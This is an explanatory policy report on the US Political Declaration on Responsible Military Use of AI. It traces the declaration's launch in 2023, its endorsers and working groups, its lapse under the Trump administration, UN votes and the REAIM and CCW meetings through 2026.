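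The United States most clearly outdid Britain with the executive order. Nover based his argument entirely on it in *Did the US steal the UK's AI thunder?*, a column for GZERO Media. Biden had imposed duties on AI companies, while Britain relied on their voluntary cooperation and planned no AI legislation in the coming session of Parliament. But this contrast came from Sunak's own policy, and it would have been just as visible if Biden had signed the order a month earlier. The difference in size between the two countries' AI industries would also have been just as visible. According to figures Bloomberg quoted, Britain's AI industry attracted $4.4 billion of investment, less than a tenth of the American total.

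"Upstaged" is therefore a fair description of the publicity on 1 November, when Harris took a good deal of the attention Sunak had hoped for, but not of what the summit achieved. The American institute did not displace the British one either. *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026) reports that the British institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, was the only body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models in 2026.

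### The part the military declaration played

The military declaration played almost no part in claims that the United States upstaged the summit. Reuters based the claim on the American AI safety institute and the speech's emphasis on short-term risks. Bloomberg and Politico added the executive order and the White House's wish to lead, and TIME, GZERO and ITPro relied on the same material. None of them cites the new endorsements of the declaration. The White House did promote the endorsements, but as the third of four initiatives in its press release about the speech, the American Presidency Project's *ICYMI*. None of the four news stories recommended in the release had a headline about military AI.

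Harris's announcement would have been an odd way to upstage Britain, which was among the declaration's endorsers. The substance can't have surprised the British government, whatever it knew about the venue.

Military AI was also outside the summit's scope. Boulanin writes that the summit dealt only with civilian applications and "did not touch on military end-use". Neither the official introduction nor the Bletchley Declaration mentions military use. Participants raised autonomous weapons at the British government's preparatory events in October, according to its *AI Safety Summit: summary of pre-Summit engagement* (2023), but the government stressed that the summary did not represent its policy.

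There are two plausible reasons for leaving military AI out of the summit. Boulanin reports that observers saw the narrow focus as a way to avoid competing with existing talks, including those on military AI. The Labour politician Darren Jones had suggested another reason in August, in UKTN's *UK summit is first step on long road to global AI safety* (2023). He predicted that if China came, the military side would be off the agenda because of China's tensions with the United States. Both explanations may be right. China, India, Israel and Ukraine all signed the Bletchley Declaration, but none of them had endorsed the American text on military AI. If the organisers had insisted on discussing weapons, they might well have lost China's signature, the one Sunak was proudest of.

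Some later accounts conflated the two events. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) wrote that Harris announced the new American policies "at the summit" and listed the military declaration with them. A reader could easily conclude that the declaration was a product of Bletchley, or a rival to it.

If the announcement competed with anything that day, it was a United Nations vote on autonomous weapons. Later on 1 November, in New York, the General Assembly's disarmament committee approved a resolution on the subject by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The resolution called for the secretary-general to collect states' views and report back, and it opened a path for talks outside the deadlocked group in Geneva. The United States and Britain both voted for it, though Boulanin notes that their support depended on the text naming the Geneva group as the main forum.

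## The declaration after London, November 2023 to 2026

### From 31 countries to almost 60

The list of endorsers grew quickly after Harris's speech. On 13 November 2023 the U.S. State Department formally launched the declaration's implementation and named 45 other governments as endorsers, 14 more than the White House had listed twelve days earlier. Including the United States, the total was 46. *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023), a Pentagon news article of 22 November, put it at 47. The extra country may have been the Dominican Republic, which Depp mentions as a new signatory but was not on the 13 November list.

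Potomac Officers Club's *State Department*, a news item for American government contractors, misreported the new figure under the headline "Nearly All US States Endorse Responsible Military AI Usage Guidance". Its writer evidently thought that 47 of the 50 US states had endorsed the text, but the 47 were national governments, including that of the United States.

By March 2024 the declaration had 54 endorsers, again counting the United States. The last official total seems to date from October 2024, when Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, said that "almost 60 nations" endorsed it. DefenseScoop's *Nearly 60 militaries now endorse U.S.-launched pledge on ‘responsible AI’* (2024) used archived web pages to identify some of the later endorsers, including Ukraine, Israel, Panama, Ethiopia and New Zealand.

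DailyAI suggested in 2023 that Ukraine and Israel stayed off the first list because they were using AI in their wars. Both were still at war when they later endorsed the declaration, so either they had other reasons for waiting or they had decided that the text would not constrain them. The second would not be surprising, since the declaration leaves so much to each government's judgment.

### One plenary and three working groups

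The State Department and the Pentagon held the first plenary meeting of endorsing states on 19 and 20 March 2024 at the University of Maryland. According to *Global Leaders Convene at UMD to Advance Responsible AI* (2024), by CISSM, the university research centre that co-hosted the meeting, 161 representatives of 60 countries took part in person or online. Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024) counts 46 endorsers, including the United States, and 14 observers among the 60, so eight of the 54 endorsers were absent.

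Madeline Mortelmans, a senior Pentagon official, told Breaking Defense it was important that the declaration was "not just a piece of paper". The governments set up three working groups to put it into practice. Together, the groups covered nine of the ten measures, leaving out only measure A, the general promise that militaries will adopt the principles.

The United States and Bahrain led the group on "assurance", which covered the most technical measures: well-defined uses, testing, and safeguards such as the ability to switch a system off. Mortelmans said the Americans felt they had the most to offer in these areas. Canada and Portugal led work on "accountability", meaning training, documentation that a military's own staff can audit, and appropriate care. Austria alone led the group on "oversight", which covered legal reviews, supervision by senior officials, and bias.

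Austria was a surprising choice because it was also leading the campaign for a treaty. Arms Control Association's *Diplomatic Debate Over Autonomous Weapons Heats Up* describes the Maryland plenary, where the United States promoted voluntary rules, as the first of two "dueling assemblies", the second being where Austria and its allies promoted a binding ban. Austria attended both, and evidently saw no contradiction in improving the voluntary rules while pressing for stronger ones.

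The governments met in private, so only the outline of their discussions is public. South Korea, Ukraine and the Netherlands described how they were developing policies to implement the measures. Unintended bias came up repeatedly, partly because a system trained on skewed data might mistake civilians for fighters. Pentagon staff demonstrated their Responsible AI Toolkit, online guidance that the department had published the previous November. Matthew Kuan Johnson, who designed much of it, said afterwards that the challenge was to get from principles to tests and metrics, "so you can actually demonstrate how you are following the principles".

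That was a good description of what the declaration lacked, and it is not clear that the working groups ever supplied it. They were supposed to work for about a year, until a second plenary in 2025. Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*, written just before the February 2026 summit in Spain, mentions the plenary and the creation of the groups but nothing they produced. The groups may have exchanged useful advice in private, but outsiders have no way to judge it.

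There is similarly little public evidence that individual states carried out the measures. The American toolkit, which other governments could use, is the clearest example of published material. But it is a guide to building and testing systems responsibly, and doesn't show that the Pentagon has done so for any particular weapon. The briefings in Maryland may have included better evidence, but they were not public.

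### What happened under Trump

Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025. Just Security reports that the declaration's process "stopped" with the change of administration and refers to the "discontinuance" of the declaration itself. The second plenary does not appear to have taken place.

The United States does not seem to have formally withdrawn from the declaration. *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), a student report for the UN's disarmament research institute, still cited the text at a State Department web address in April 2026. This is weak evidence of intent, since governments leave many old documents online. The United States also had little reason to withdraw, because the declaration creates no legal duties and has no procedure for leaving. An administration that has lost interest can just stop holding meetings. The declaration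 is best described as having lapsed in practice, though the United States has not publicly renounced it.

The United States has therefore not done some of what endorsing states said they "will" do, above all continuing the discussions and promoting the measures to other countries. But the ten measures themselves mostly concern what a military does at home, so a government could follow them without attending a plenary.

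In January 2026 the Pentagon, by then renamed the Department of War, published an AI strategy that called for "hard-nosed realism" in place of "utopian idealism". According to Just Security, the strategy mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle and restricts AI only to "any lawful use". That standard is close to measure B of the declaration, but most of the other measures, such as those on training and testing, call for more than lawful use. The strategy's lack of attention to responsible AI does not by itself cancel the Pentagon's older rules on testing and review, but it gives officials less reason to prioritize them.

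Five months later, the administration sounded more careful. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that directs agencies to adopt AI faster, but also to make sure that systems in the field are "robust, steerable, controllable" and preserve clear accountability. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) saw the memorandum and an executive order on AI security from the same week as signs of a "more cautious, custodial stance". Klare had criticized the declaration and has no obvious reason to favor Trump.

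The memorandum's aims overlap with the declaration's measures on testing and safeguards, and with its reference to a responsible chain of command. So the administration still accepts some of the declaration's substance, but it has stopped trying to get other countries to accept it.

### The vote at the United Nations

The United States showed its new position most clearly at the UN. In 2024 it supported a General Assembly resolution on military AI introduced by the Netherlands and South Korea, the founders of the REAIM summits. The resolution asked the secretary-general to collect states' views and report on them. When the same two countries proposed a follow-up in the Assembly's disarmament committee in October 2025, the United States voted against it.

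American diplomats said the resolution risked leading to "a global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology and over American forces. They also argued that deciding the future of AI at the UN would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation. Grantland and colleagues note that the administration similarly complained in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 that "too many" international efforts had promoted burdensome regulation.

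The objection was out of proportion to the resolution, whose main practical step was to arrange three days of informal talks in Geneva in June 2026. Such talks could not control any army's technology. The Americans had a stronger case that the resolution might lead further. Guterres had recommended a dedicated UN process on military AI, and according to Just Security, the Geneva meeting seemed to be preparing for a formal working group. Still, a working group could not have imposed rules on the United States either.

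The full General Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter of the SIPRI yearbook. The United States, Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia voted against it. On the same day, the United States voted against a resolution on autonomous weapons, although it had supported the previous year's version. Bruun and colleagues suggest that the likely reasons included the change of administration, rising international tensions and objections to the wording.

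Most of the countries that had endorsed the American declaration supported the military AI resolution that the United States opposed. Of the 45 foreign governments on the State Department's list of 13 November 2023, at least 37 sponsored the resolution, and none voted against it or abstained. Israel, which endorsed the declaration later, was the exception. The United States had spent two years asking these governments to support international cooperation on military AI before it changed its position.

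### The summits in Seoul and A Coruña

At the second REAIM summit, in Seoul in September 2024, more than 60 countries supported a "Blueprint for Action", a list of 20 non-binding actions. The United States was actively involved. China declined to support the blueprint, mainly because it called for humans to stay involved in decisions about using nuclear weapons.

A similar clause had been cut from the Political Declaration a year earlier. The Lima statement came only two months after Seoul, so China probably objected more to the wording or the setting than to the principle.

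The third summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026, after a delay of several months. Only 35 of the 85 countries that attended endorsed its outcome document, "Pathways to Action", and neither the United States nor China was among them. *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, an article by Horowitz and Kahn for the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that both countries sent much smaller delegations than they had to Seoul.

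The American change of course may explain the drop from about 60 supporters to 35. A Reuters report in Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), offers some support for this. Several delegates said that tensions between the United States and Europe, and uncertainty about where the relationship was heading, had made countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. Horowitz and Kahn likewise think it is hard for governments to commit to principles that the great powers might oppose.

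But this can't be the whole explanation, because most governments were willing to disagree with Washington in public. Two months earlier, 167 countries had voted for the UN resolution despite open American opposition. A vote for three days of talks commits a government to almost nothing, while the organisers of A Coruña wanted their document to deal with putting legal and policy principles into practice. Some governments may have hesitated to endorse it because they would then have had to act on it.

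### Who should carry on

Michael Horowitz, who directs a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, and Lauren Kahn, who had welcomed the declaration in 2023, think other countries should take over the useful parts of the declaration. They argue that militaries are adopting AI quickly, with haphazard policies or none, and want practical help in using it safely, while UN talks move slowly and concentrate on restrictions. Horowitz and Kahn propose that the REAIM summits absorb some of the training and advice that the declaration's process used to provide. They want "middle powers" such as the Netherlands, South Korea and Spain to lead this, and advise them not to worry too much about whether the United States and China take part.

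Parts of this look feasible. Canada, Portugal and Austria were already leading two of the three working groups, and armies can compare training courses and legal reviews without American help. American leadership on testing is harder to replace, since the Pentagon had taken charge of that group because of its expertise. Just Security also hopes that the summits can fill the gap, but acknowledges that much of the world's AI comes from the United States and that the rules are less likely to spread without a major military power behind them.

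For supporters of a treaty, the same events are an argument against relying on voluntary rules at all. Klare had warned of violations in 2023, but one election was enough to end the meetings, without the United States needing to violate anything or anyone having to explain why. A government that wants to leave a treaty usually has to give formal notice, which at least makes the decision public and gives opponents a chance to fight it.

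Treaties have this advantage only if states can agree on one, and the events of November 2026 were discouraging. A review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva to decide what should follow twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count of supporters halfway through the week. Because the conference works by consensus, that majority was not enough. The countries agreed only to "elaborate" a possible agreement by 2028, with no commitment to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

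Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that at about two in the morning on the last night, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three both were gone. Løvold, who works for a group that supports a treaty, also blames the United States for helping to weaken the text earlier in the week. The account of the final hours mostly concerns Russia, but the agreement lets either country veto binding rules later.

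The conference also offers some evidence on campaigners' 2023 charge that the American declaration would undermine the push for a treaty. Seven countries had formally proposed starting negotiations: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. All except Brazil and Mexico had endorsed the declaration. The other five clearly still did not think voluntary rules were enough.
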